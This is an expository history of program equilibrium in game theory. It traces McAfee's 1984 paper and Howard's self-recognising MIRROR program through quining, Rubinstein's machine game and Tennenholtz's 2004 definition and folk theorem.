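# McAfee's "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions" (1984) and program equilibrium

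## The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In May 1984 the economist R. Preston McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, wrote an unpublished paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. It contains a program that cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if its opponent is the same program. Writers on games between programs remember the paper as an early demonstration that self-interested players can cooperate in a single play if their programs can read each other. The subject got its present name, program equilibrium, some twenty years later.

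### The case for defection

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can confess (defect) or stay silent (cooperate).

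Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a paper that reached McAfee's result independently, gives the game these payoffs, with Row's first in each cell:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better for Row by one unit in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column.

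A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is an outcome with one cooperator, who can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. A player who cooperates with probability *p* gets *p* units less on average than by defecting, whatever the other player does, so randomising does not produce another equilibrium. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although it gives each player half of what mutual cooperation would.

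The game considered here is played only once. In the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, by contrast, programs played the same opponent about 200 times and could base their moves on its earlier ones. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. Players in a long series can answer a defection with later defections, and cooperation can be an equilibrium when nobody knows which round will be the last. If the players do know, the standard analysis again leads to defection throughout, because the last round is a one-shot game, and once both players expect defection there, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it. A one-shot game has no later rounds in which to reward or punish anyone, so an argument for cooperating in it can't rely on future rewards or punishments.

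### Two reasoners who think alike

Anatol Rapoport, who submitted Tit for Tat, had made such a case for cooperating in 1966. As Howard restates it, Row starts from the standard game-theoretic premise that each player is fully rational and has complete knowledge of the game, including the other's rationality. Column therefore reasons much as Row does about the same problem and must reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. This leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both, so Row should cooperate. Rapoport did not press the point hard, and he later supported Nigel Howard's theory of "metagames", in which players choose rules for responding to one another's rules.

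Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, pressed the argument much harder. He compared the players to two schoolchildren in distant counties who each divide 507 by 13 and get 39 without influencing each other. He argued that if reason alone determines what to do in the dilemma, it determines the same choice for everyone, and rational players can count on that. He called players superrational if they do count on it and know that the others do too.

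Hofstadter also tried the game on twenty friends. Each sent in one move, which counted against all nineteen others, for payoffs of $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, $5 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator. Everyone would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. The result is weak evidence against the argument, which assumes that the players know one another to be rational. Hofstadter later wished that his letter had stressed this assumption. The result does suggest that the assumption is hard to satisfy among people, even clever ones who know the puzzle. Some of the six also cooperated for reasons other than the argument, including one who said he did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

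Sidney Nagel, one of the defectors, gave what is still the main objection. His choice would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the others' moves as fixed, and against fixed moves defection has the higher payoff. The disagreement is about which probability to use. Take Howard's payoffs, and let *q* be the probability that Column makes the same move as Row. Cooperation then has an expected payoff of 2*q* and defection one of 3 − 2*q*, so cooperation is better whenever *q* exceeds three quarters. Under Nagel's reasoning, Column instead cooperates with some fixed probability *r*, whatever Row does. Cooperation then has an expected payoff of 2*r* and defection one of 2*r* + 1, so defection is better by one unit for every value of *r*.

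Hofstadter replied that his argument requires no telepathy. A child who finds a mistake in her own division changes her opinion about what the other children have written, without changing their answers. That is right, but a defector can accept it and still point out that defecting gains one more unit whatever the others have written. Philosophers divide in the same way over Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor forecasts whether a player will take one box or two and fills the boxes accordingly before the player chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can face exactly this problem, and reports that both positions still have committed defenders.

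### Programs in place of players

Howard avoided the debate over free will and backward causation by having each player submit a computer program. Each program receives the other's text as input before it chooses a move. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the base game, the ordinary game whose moves the programs choose, and the contest between programs is the program game.

The change affects both sides of the earlier dispute. Whether two players think alike had been a matter of conjecture, but a program can check whether two programs have the same text. Nagel's objection no longer applies in its old form, because Column's program reads the text that Row submits, and Row can therefore change that program's move by submitting a different text. Defection still dominates cooperation in the base game, but a program that always defects is not necessarily the best one to submit.

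McAfee's title and much of the later literature use terms from computability theory. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. A function is effectively computable if a mechanical procedure could work out its value, given unlimited time and no errors. Keller (2010), in *Effective Computability*, calls "effective" an informal term, which the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis makes precise by equating effectively computable functions with those that a Turing machine can compute. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a program. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, requires the coding to be mechanical in both directions, so that giving someone the number amounts to giving them the program's text. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any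 program and input, whether the program will ever stop. No program can do this correctly in every case.

Howard credits the idea of players who recognise one another's type to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who suggested studying games between players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) lists McAfee's 1984 paper among its references, and Howard's acknowledgement does not settle whether Binmore or McAfee had the idea first. Binmore did not think the idea rescued cooperation. He wanted a theory of rational play to cover opponents who reason differently and to include the ability to exploit their mistakes. He compared a theorist who assumed that all opponents think alike to the bridge expert who usually loses and explains that the others played incorrectly. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues,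 2014) quotes this passage and adds that Binmore's analysis rejects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. His complaint identifies a real gap in Rapoport's argument, which gives no advice about an opponent who is not similar.

An obvious way to deal with an unfamiliar opponent is to run its program and see what it does. Suppose Row submits a program with the instruction "run the opponent's program on my text, and make whatever move it makes". If Column's program always defects or always cooperates, the simulation ends at once and Row's program makes the same move. But if Column submits the same program as Row, Row's program simulates Column's, which simulates Row's, and so on. Each simulation waits for the result of the one inside it, so none ever finishes and neither program makes a move.

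More computing power would not help, because the two programs' instructions do not determine an answer. If each program copies the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the instructions. If one program copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies them. A program also cannot screen out in advance every opponent that never finishes, because a general test for such opponents would solve the halting problem.

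One remedy is a time limit, which Howard's rules require. A program might simulate *N* steps of its opponent, copy the opponent's move if the simulation has finished by then, and defect otherwise. This always yields a move, but it gives the wrong result when the program meets a copy of itself, the case that matters most to Rapoport's argument. Each copy simulates *N* steps of the other, which takes more than *N* steps, so neither sees the other finish, and both defect.

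### Texts that describe themselves

Unlike running two programs, comparing their texts always terminates. A program could check its opponent's text symbol by symbol against a copy of its own, but it would first need to obtain that copy. In the set-up Nakayama describes, each program receives its opponent's Gödel number but never its own. The programmer cannot simply paste the whole program into itself, because a finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else.

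Quining gets round this. It means writing a program so that it can reconstruct its own text without being given it, and an English sentence can do the same:

> Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A person who follows this instruction writes down exactly the line above. The quotation marks contain only half of the line, but the person writes that half twice, once without quotation marks, which reproduces the instruction, and once with them, which reproduces the quotation. A program built this way doesn't have to print the text it reconstructs. It can compare the text with another one or pass it to another program as input.

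Kleene's recursion theorem, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, establishes that the trick works for any computable task. Write φₑ for the function that program number *e* computes. For every computable function *f* of two numbers, the theorem provides a number *e* such that

φₑ(*x*) ≃ *f*(*e*, *x*) for every *x*,

where the sign ≃ means that the two sides have the same value or that neither has one. In other words, a programmer may write instructions that refer to "my own number", and some program will carry them out correctly, although nobody supplies it with that number.

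The proof follows the same plan as the English sentence. Let *D*(*n*) be the number of the program that, on input *x*, runs program *n* on the pair (*n*, *x*). A program can compute *D*(*n*) from *n* mechanically, so some program, number *m*, computes *f*(*D*(*n*), *x*) from the pair (*n*, *x*). Let *e* be *D*(*m*). On input *x*, program *e* runs program *m* on the pair (*m*, *x*), so it outputs *f*(*D*(*m*), *x*), which is *f*(*e*, *x*). The number *m* corresponds to the words in quotation marks, and *D* to the instruction to use them twice.

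The theorem does not guarantee that the program will stop. If *f* simulates the opponent, two such programs will run for ever when they play each other. But if *f* only compares two numbers, with the rule "cooperate if *x* equals *e*, and defect otherwise", every run ends, and program *e* is the self-recognising program that McAfee and Howard each found.

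## What McAfee's paper contains, and Howard's independent result

McAfee taught at Western Ontario from 1981 to 1990, and his May 1984 paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. Howard called it unpublished in 1988, and Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives only an address on McAfee's website for it. McAfee's page on RePEc, an index of economics research, is titled *Randolph Preston McAfee* and lists four reports from 1984 that he wrote or co-wrote for the department at Western Ontario. This paper is not one of them, so it may have circulated outside the department's numbered series. The evidence is weak, because the page also attributes several of his colleagues' reports to him.

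The text of McAfee's paper was not accessible for this report, so everything below about its contents comes from people who cite it.

The earliest of them is Howard, who learned of the paper just as his own was about to go to print. He added a note crediting McAfee with independently establishing "this result, and its application to the PD". The note belongs to a sentence about proving that a program can recognise itself, so "this result" is the existence of such a program. Barasz and colleagues describe McAfee's program and Howard's together. They report that each always returns an answer, cooperates with itself, and never cooperates with an opponent that defects, and that both papers obtained the program by quining. Oesterheld cites McAfee for a theoretical discussion of programs that reproduce their own text, and credits McAfee and Howard with first showing that programs which read each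 other can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

None of the three describes McAfee's formal model, states a theorem of his in his own terms, or reports how much of the paper concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also leave it unclear whether his players choose their programs strategically, and whether he claimed that a pair of self-recognising programs is an equilibrium. Oesterheld's wording suggests, though not strongly, that he did. Oesterheld presents mutual cooperation as one of the new equilibrium outcomes that reading source code makes possible, but in the same sentence he also credits Howard, who never applied the term "Nash equilibrium" to his programs. Barasz and colleagues mention equilibrium only when they discuss the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who defined program equilibrium in 2004.

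The details that follow are Howard's. None of these readers credits McAfee with the tournament, the name MIRROR, the BASIC listing or the replies to objections, and he may have built his program differently.

### A tournament of masked players

Howard imagined a tournament in which the players wear masks. A player cannot identify the individual it is facing or tell whether they have met before, but it receives the opponent's program as data. Two players are of the same type if they have the same program, so a player can recognise its opponent's type. Several copies of each program enter, and every player meets every other player once. A program may store the results of earlier games, but Howard counts stored data as part of the program, so a player changes its own type each time it records a result.

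Programs in Axelrod's tournaments could recognize and remember individual opponents, but could not read their program text. J. Graaskamp's entry still tested whether its opponent was a copy of itself, based on the opponent's first 56 moves. A one-shot game has no earlier moves, so the masked players must judge from the program text alone.

Howard called the self-recognising program MIRROR. Kleene's theorem guarantees that such a program exists, but Howard also wrote one out, first in English and then in BASIC, a simple programming language.

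The English version is a passage of instructions followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Call the passage *T*, so that the whole algorithm reads *T* "*T*". The instructions tell whoever follows them to take the text under examination and make two checks:

1. The text must begin with the words that stand in quotation marks at the end of the algorithm, which are *T*.
2. The rest of the text must consist of those same words again, this time inside quotation marks.

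The verdict is "same algorithm" if the text passes both checks and "different algorithm" otherwise. A text that passes the first check begins with *T*, and if it also passes the second, the rest of it is "*T*". The only text that passes both is therefore *T* "*T*", which is the algorithm itself. This method uses the quining trick again, this time to check a text rather than to write one.

The BASIC version works the same way. It has 37 lines, numbered in tens. Lines 10 to 180 are the instructions. Lines 190 to 360 copy those instructions in order, each after the word DATA, which makes the computer store the rest of the line instead of carrying it out. Line 370 is "END". For instance, line 60 is "REPEAT", and line 240 is "DATA REPEAT".

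When the program runs, it goes through its stored lines twice. On the first pass, it puts a line number in front of each stored line and compares the result with the corresponding line of the opponent's program, which checks lines 10 to 180. On the second pass, it does the same but inserts the word DATA after the number, which checks lines 190 to 360. Finally, it checks that line 370 is "END". At the first mismatch, it prints "Different Program" and stops. If it finds none, it prints "Same Program".

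The listing prints "Same Program" or "Different Program" rather than a move. A programmer could turn it into MIRROR by replacing the first phrase with C and the second with D, both in the instructions and in the stored copies of them.

### Why no other program does better

Suppose that Row and Column both submit MIRROR, which we can call *M*. Each program finds that the other's text matches its own, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. Now let Row submit some other program *B* while Column keeps *M*. Column's program finds a mismatch and defects. Row then gets 0 if *B* cooperates and 1 if *B* defects. If *B* cooperates with probability *p*, Row gets 1 − *p* on average. Writing *u*(*X*, *Y*) for the payoff to a player who submits *X* against *Y*,

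*u*(*B*, *M*) ≤ 1 < 2 = *u*(*M*, *M*) for every *B* different from *M*.

The game is symmetric, so Column can't gain by switching either, and a pair of MIRRORs is a Nash equilibrium of the program game. *loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives essentially this proof in a few lines. It doesn't matter how sophisticated *B* is, because even a program that could simulate MIRROR perfectly would only predict that MIRROR was going to defect.

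Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since no program can get more than 1 against an opponent that always defects. Self-recognition therefore makes cooperation possible for self-interested players, but cooperation is not the only reasonable outcome. Rapoport's argument, if it worked, would have established that cooperation is the only reasonable outcome.

Howard argued for MIRROR's stability in terms taken from evolutionary biology. A population is stable in this sense if any small group of invaders scores less than the existing members and dies out over the generations. To compare MIRROR with unconditional defection, he considered a tournament with five copies of each. Every player plays nine games, four against its own type and five against the other:

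| | Against MIRROR | Against defectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each MIRROR** | 4 × 2 = 8 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 13 |
| **Each defector** | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 9 |

MIRROR defects against defectors, so both score the same in those games, and it scores one point more against a copy of itself than it would if both defected. With *m* copies of MIRROR and *d* defectors, each MIRROR scores 2(*m* − 1) + *d* and each defector scores *m* + *d* − 1, a difference of *m* − 1. A single MIRROR therefore ties with the defectors, and two or more copies beat them, however many defectors there are. Adding programs that always cooperate would not change the difference, since MIRROR and the defectors would both score 3 points against each of them.

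Howard asserted that small groups of invaders would do badly in a population of MIRRORs, and a calculation confirms this. An invader gets at most 1 from each MIRROR. A group of *k* identical invaders does best by cooperating with each other and defecting against the *m* MIRRORs, which gives each invader 2(*k* − 1) + *m*. Each MIRROR scores 2(*m* − 1) + *k*, which is higher by *m* − *k*, so the MIRRORs stay ahead as long as they outnumber the invaders.

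### Whether two copies are two players

Howard anticipated the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual, so they are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He replied that a more elaborate program could look for the subroutine (a self-contained piece of code) that its opponent uses to play the game, and cooperate if that subroutine matched its own. The two programs could differ in every other respect. They could even keep records of different past games, as long as the subroutine did not consult them. Howard said they would share a "gene" for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma but be separate individuals, as twins are.

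This reply separates the players but makes recognition harder. A program might contain the right subroutine and never use it, so the inspecting program must work out which part of its opponent's code will choose the move. The halting problem means that no method can do this for every program. The organisers could avoid this problem by requiring every entrant to keep its move-choosing code in a fixed place, and by running only that code.

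Another of Howard's examples answers the objection more directly. He pointed out that the algorithm is easy to modify to produce two programs, *P* and *Q*, that recognise each other but not themselves. One way is to end their texts with different marks and have each program check whether its opponent's text matches its own except for having the other mark at the end. *P* and *Q* then cooperate with each other, while two copies of *P* defect, as do two copies of *Q*. The equilibrium proof still holds, because if a player replaces *P* with any other program, *Q* defects. Cooperation therefore requires each program to identify the other exactly, but the two don't have to be identical. Howard offered the pair as a model of symbiosis.

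The objection is even weaker if the players are the people who submit the programs. Each of them makes a separate choice and receives a separate payoff, and the proof depends on what happens if one of them submits a different program.

Howard distinguished MIRROR's cooperation from the familiar cooperation between relatives. He argued that relatives who share genes aren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma at all, because what counts for the common genes is the sum of the two payoffs. In the original table, that sum is 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if only one player cooperates, and 2 for mutual defection, so each relative does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. With MIRROR, the payoffs remain separate, and players would still prefer the 3 points for defecting against a cooperator if they could get them.

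Biologists had already considered a closer parallel, called the green-beard effect. A single gene gives its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also makes them behave altruistically towards others with the label. A mutant that has the beard without the altruism can exploit the altruists. Howard noted that MIRROR is safe from such mutants because its label is the program itself, so any change to its behaviour changes the label. He doubted that direct recognition of genetic code ever occurs in nature. His subroutine version is less safe, because a mutant program could carry the subroutine without using it.

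### Programs that differ by a space

MIRROR's protection against impostors also makes it defect against harmless opponents. Howard admitted that anyone could make a second self-recognising program by copying his listing, adding spaces to one line, and changing the corresponding DATA line. The two versions make the same move against any third program, and each cooperates with copies of itself, but they defect against each other.

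In a tournament between ten copies of one version, every player scores 9 × 2 = 18. If five players use one version and five use the other, each scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13, even if the versions differ only by a few spaces. MIRROR scored the same when the other five players were unconditional defectors. Howard remarked that people also divide into groups over minute differences, and he considered cooperating with a wider range of opponents without being open to exploitation a genuine problem.

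The exact-match requirement also limits how far MIRROR vindicates Rapoport. Players who submit MIRROR need some way to settle on the same text beforehand, whereas Rapoport's players needed only to reason alike.

Howard did describe a program that gets cooperation from opponents with quite different texts, but it depends on an advantage in computing speed. Suppose every program has the same fixed time to choose a move, and a "superior" program on a fast computer can work out within that time what an "inferior" program on a slow one will do against it. The superior program then makes the move it predicts the inferior program will make. Howard called this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT. An inferior program gets 2 against it by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does better to cooperate. Howard observed that the inferior program in effect faces Newcomb's problem, with the superior program as the predictor.

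He then imagined several people writing programs for slow computers, each with a listing of the superior program. Each person's program cooperates with the superior program and with copies of itself, and defects against everything else. Suppose there are five superior players, which also recognise their own copies, and five players of each of two inferior types. A superior player gets cooperation in all fourteen of its games and scores 28. An inferior player cooperates with the five superior players and its four copies, but it and the five players of the other inferior type defect against each other, so it scores 23.

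A still faster computer would allow a program that could forecast the superior one. The same is true if the rules set no time limit and require only that every program eventually stop. A program that simulates *N* steps of its opponent can then forecast those with a smaller *N*. Since there is no largest *N*, Howard concluded that no program would be superior to all the others.

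## Tennenholtz's definition of 2004 and its sources

Howard's conclusion that no program is superior to all the others is part of a wider problem. Around 1990, several economists asked whether a program can always respond rationally to an opponent whose text it can read. Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine always plays correctly given its opponent's choice. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that two players whose algorithms are common knowledge can both act rationally if they play only games from a natural solvable class and meet only opponents with rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Other combinations of games and opponents also allow rational play, but each needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. A player must therefore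 know in advance what sort of opponent to expect, and Binmore had objected to theories that assume this.

### Rubinstein's machine game

Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, gives an example that makes the difficulty concrete. Each program reads the other's text but does not receive its own. If a program never stops, or stops without naming a legal move, its player makes a default move. In this game the default is *b* for both players:

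| | Column plays *a* | Column plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays *a*** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays *b*** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays *c*** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Row's best reply to *a* is *a*, and its best reply to *b* is *c*. Suppose Column's program reconstructs its own text, runs Row's program on it, and then plays *b* if the result is *a* and *a* if the result is *c*. Neither move by Row is then a best reply. If Row's program picks *b* or never stops, Row plays *b*, which is never a best reply. So no program for Row gives a best reply to every opponent. Column gives up some payoff when it plays *b* to prevent a best reply, since *a* is better for Column whatever Row does.

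In other games, a program that always makes the best reply exists. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players get nothing unless they choose the same move, but Row prefers that both play *a* (payoffs of 2 and 1) and Column prefers that both play *b* (1 and 2). If the default is *b* for both, Row can submit a program that simulates Column's program and copies the result. If the simulation never ends, both players default to *b* and still match. If the two defaults differ, no such program exists. Rubinstein drew a modest lesson from this, and thought that simpler limits on time, program size and the ability to compute caused the more interesting problems for theories of rational choice.

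He then considered which program a player should submit, and called the resulting program game a "machine game". In the machine game for the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of a self-recognising program are an equilibrium, as in Howard's paper. Rubinstein extended the point to every two-player game. He called an outcome enforceable if each player has some action that leaves the other no better off than in that outcome, whatever the other does. Every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome of the machine game. In the short proof, which Rubinstein left as an exercise, each player submits a program that makes the agreed move if the opponent's text is the expected one, and otherwise takes the action that leaves the opponent no better off.

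Rubinstein cited McAfee. In his bibliographic notes, he says that the self-recognising machine follows Howard and adds "see also McAfee (1984)". His reference list gives the paper as a "Mimeo", an unpublished typescript. Anderlini cited Howard, but it is uncertain whether he also cited McAfee. The mathematics database MaRDI lists eight references for Anderlini's paper. McAfee's paper is not among the five with titles, but it could be one of the three without.

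### A language without loops

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (*Games and Economic Behavior*, 2004) begins with the internet, where software agents such as eBay's bidding proxies already acted for their users. Its main idea is that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. This idea comes from John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer. In Tennenholtz's example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each would rather have both disk spaces open than both closed, but would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open.

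In the model, each player submits a program in an agreed language, and a computer runs all of the programs. Tennenholtz specified a small language for the purpose. A program can store a strategy in a variable, test whether two items are the same, and branch according to the answer. The command DO names a probability for each available move and ends the run. The language has no loops, so every program stops. It also has some built-in terms:

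- P1, P2 and so on stand for the text of each player's program.
- MY PROGRAM stands for the text of the program in which the term occurs.
- MY INDEX stands for the number of the player who submitted that program.

The self-recognising program then fits on one line:

> IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0); ELSE DO(0, 1); STOP

The first number after DO is the probability of cooperating and the second is the probability of defecting. Howard needed 37 lines of BASIC for the same test. In Tennenholtz's definition, the computer supplies both texts, so quining is unnecessary, and the halting problem does not arise. Tennenholtz noted that players could use a richer language if the rules required every program to reach a DO command whatever the other players submitted. He assumed that anyone who submits a faulty program receives a very low payoff and everyone else a very high one.

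Write *Uᵢ*(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*) for player *i*'s expected payoff when the players submit the programs *p*₁ to *pₙ*. These programs are a program equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative program *p′ᵢ*,

*Uᵢ*(*p*₁, …, *p′ᵢ*, …, *pₙ*) ≤ *Uᵢ*(*p*₁, …, *pᵢ*, …, *pₙ*).

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Tennenholtz's first theorem is that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. The proof is the same as the one for MIRROR.

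Programs in this language can test whether two submitted texts are equal, but they cannot search a text for a particular passage, compare it with a stored one or run it. The language therefore has no counterpart to Howard's programs *P* and *Q*, which recognise each other but not themselves. If two players submit different texts, each program's move stays the same as long as the texts differ, so either player could switch to a program that makes the best reply to the other's move. Two different texts can therefore be in equilibrium only if their moves are already a Nash equilibrium of the base game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Cooperation in equilibrium requires identical texts, including the spacing.

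A test of whether two programs behave alike would accept more pairs of programs than a test of whether their texts match. *Can a Turing Player identify itself?* proves that the functional equivalence of two Turing machines is undecidable, so no program can carry out the behavioral test in every case in a general programming language. Comparing texts is a crude substitute, but it always gives an answer.

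### The folk theorem

"Folk theorem" is the name for a family of results about repeated games. Roughly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least their minimax payoff, because they can punish a deviation in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved a version for single-round games, in which the programs carry out the punishment at once.

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In symbols, it is

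*vᵢ* = min over *s*₋ᵢ of max over *sᵢ* of *uᵢ*(*sᵢ*, *s*₋ᵢ),

where *sᵢ* is player *i*'s strategy and *s*₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of all the others, who may randomise independently of one another. A set of payoffs is feasible if the players can obtain it on average by each choosing a strategy, possibly a random one. It is individually rational if every player *i* gets at least *vᵢ*. Tennenholtz's second theorem is that the payoffs possible in program equilibrium are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational.

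To reach a given set of such payoffs, all players submit the same text, which works as follows:

1. For every pair of players *i* and *j*, store the strategy that *j* should use to help hold *i* to the minimax payoff.
2. Store each player's part in the agreed strategies.
3. Go through the other players in order. If player *i*'s text differs from MY PROGRAM, play the stored punishment against *i* and stop.
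4. If every text matches, play the agreed strategy for MY INDEX.

The last step lets identical programs make different moves. If everyone submits this text, everyone plays the agreed strategies. If player *i* alone submits something else, every other program finds the mismatch and plays its part in the punishment, so player *i* gets at most *vᵢ*, which is no more than the agreed payoff. If two players deviate at once, each remaining program punishes only the first mismatch it finds, but this doesn't affect the equilibrium, which requires only that no player gain by deviating alone.

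Tennenholtz's printed proof stops there, although the theorem also requires that every program equilibrium give each player at least the minimax payoff. This is easy to prove in his language. If a player submits a text that differs from all the others, the other programs' moves don't depend on what else it contains, so the player can choose the best reply to those moves and get at least *vᵢ*. With two players, the claim also holds in richer languages, because von Neumann's minimax theorem gives each player a random strategy that guarantees *vᵢ* against any opponent. With three or more players and a richer language, the claim needs a further argument, because the others' programs could adjust the punishment to the deviator's text.

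### Unequal bargains

The theorem covers many outcomes besides full cooperation. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs, and suppose that the agreed strategies are for player 1 always to cooperate and for player 2 to defect with probability 1/4. The average payoffs are

- player 1: ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 1.5
- player 2: ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 2.25

The minimax payoff is 1 for both players, because a player whose opponent defects can do no better than defect too. Both payoffs exceed 1, so the arrangement is a program equilibrium. Player 1 would gain by defecting if player 2's behaviour stayed the same. But defecting requires a different text, and player 2's program defects with certainty against any different text, so player 1 would get at most 1 instead of 1.5.

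More generally, let player 1 cooperate with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*. Their average payoffs are 1 − *p* + 2*q* and 1 − *q* + 2*p*. Both are at least 1 when neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other. Every such pair of probabilities is a program equilibrium, from mutual defection (*p* = *q* = 0) to mutual cooperation (*p* = *q* = 1). At one extreme, if player 1 always cooperates and player 2 does so half the time, the payoffs are 1 and 2.5. The theorem gives no reason to expect any one of these outcomes over the others, and the players must still agree on a text. Tennenholtz added that real programs could match some probabilities only approximately, because computers store numbers with limited precision.

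In a footnote, Tennenholtz remarked that the result does not use a "convex hull" of programs. The convex hull of a game's payoffs contains every weighted average of the payoffs in its table. Players in a repeated game can obtain such averages by alternating between outcomes, and players in a one-shot game could do so by following a shared coin toss. His programs randomise separately, without a shared coin.

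This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where the players can already reach every point in the convex hull by randomising separately. It does matter in the Battle of the Sexes, where a shared fair coin would let the players choose between the two matching outcomes and get 1.5 each on average. If they randomise separately, they sometimes fail to match, and the highest equal payoff they can get is 0.75 each. Tennenholtz left mixtures of programs for further study.

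Some accounts credit this folk theorem to both Rubinstein and Tennenholtz. Rubinstein published the central construction six years earlier, but only for two players and without randomising. The lack of randomising matters in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a unit from the other if the coins match and loses a unit if they differ. Any fixed punishment lets its target choose the winning side, so no outcome is enforceable in Rubinstein's sense. But a player who tosses a fair coin holds the other to an average of 0, and Tennenholtz's theorem gives an equilibrium with that payoff. Tennenholtz also covered any number of players, and named and formally defined program equilibrium.

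### Whom Tennenholtz cited

The version of the paper on Tennenholtz's site does not mention McAfee in the text or in its sixteen references. The references also omit Howard's 1988 paper and Rubinstein's 1998 book, but they include Rubinstein's 1986 article on finite automata in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, along with other work on players with limited memory. Tennenholtz described the similarities between his paper and earlier lines of research as mostly superficial.

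MaRDI lists twelve references for the journal version of *Program Equilibrium*. Ten have titles, and none of those is by McAfee or Howard. All ten also appear in the list on Tennenholtz's site. Howard's paper is unlikely to be one of the two untitled entries, since MaRDI gives its title among Anderlini's references. The evidence about McAfee is weaker, because a database of published mathematics might omit an unpublished typescript.

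The name Howard occurs once in the text on Tennenholtz's site. Tennenholtz wrote that program equilibrium offers a rigorous way to implement conditional moves, "as discussed by e.g. Howard and Danielson", and referred readers to the section on transparency in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the June 1998 text of the article, the Howard in that section is Nigel Howard, who developed the theory of metagames and, according to the article, was probably the first to study conditional strategies systematically. The section does not mention J. V. Howard, who wrote the 1988 paper.

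A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, which cites works from 2005, has a parenthesis recommending J. V. Howard's "earlier enlightening discussion" of players as programs. It is unclear whether that parenthesis was already there when Tennenholtz consulted the article. But even in the later version, "Howard" without initials means Nigel Howard, and the article attributes to him the conditional strategies that Tennenholtz had in mind. Tennenholtz therefore almost certainly meant Nigel Howard.

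The philosopher Peter Danielson, the other person Tennenholtz named, had come closer to program equilibrium. According to the encyclopedia, Danielson treated an agent as a computer program that other programs may read and execute. He constructed programs that cooperated with copies of themselves and defected against unconditional defectors, but against some opponents they could not produce a move. Tennenholtz avoided this problem by having programs compare texts without executing them.

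## How later work credits McAfee and repairs the program

Many later papers start the history of program games with Tennenholtz. Others start with McAfee but differ on what they credit him with. Barasz and colleagues coined the name CliqueBot for the program that cooperates only with a "clique" of identical copies. They attribute the algorithm to McAfee and Howard, and credit Tennenholtz with noting that it gives a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

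In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) attribute the program to McAfee and describe it as a Nash equilibrium of the program game. They write it as one line of pseudocode in the notation they use for their own programs, so the line is not evidence of McAfee's wording. Their description would be true even if McAfee never mentioned equilibrium, so it doesn't show whether he did.

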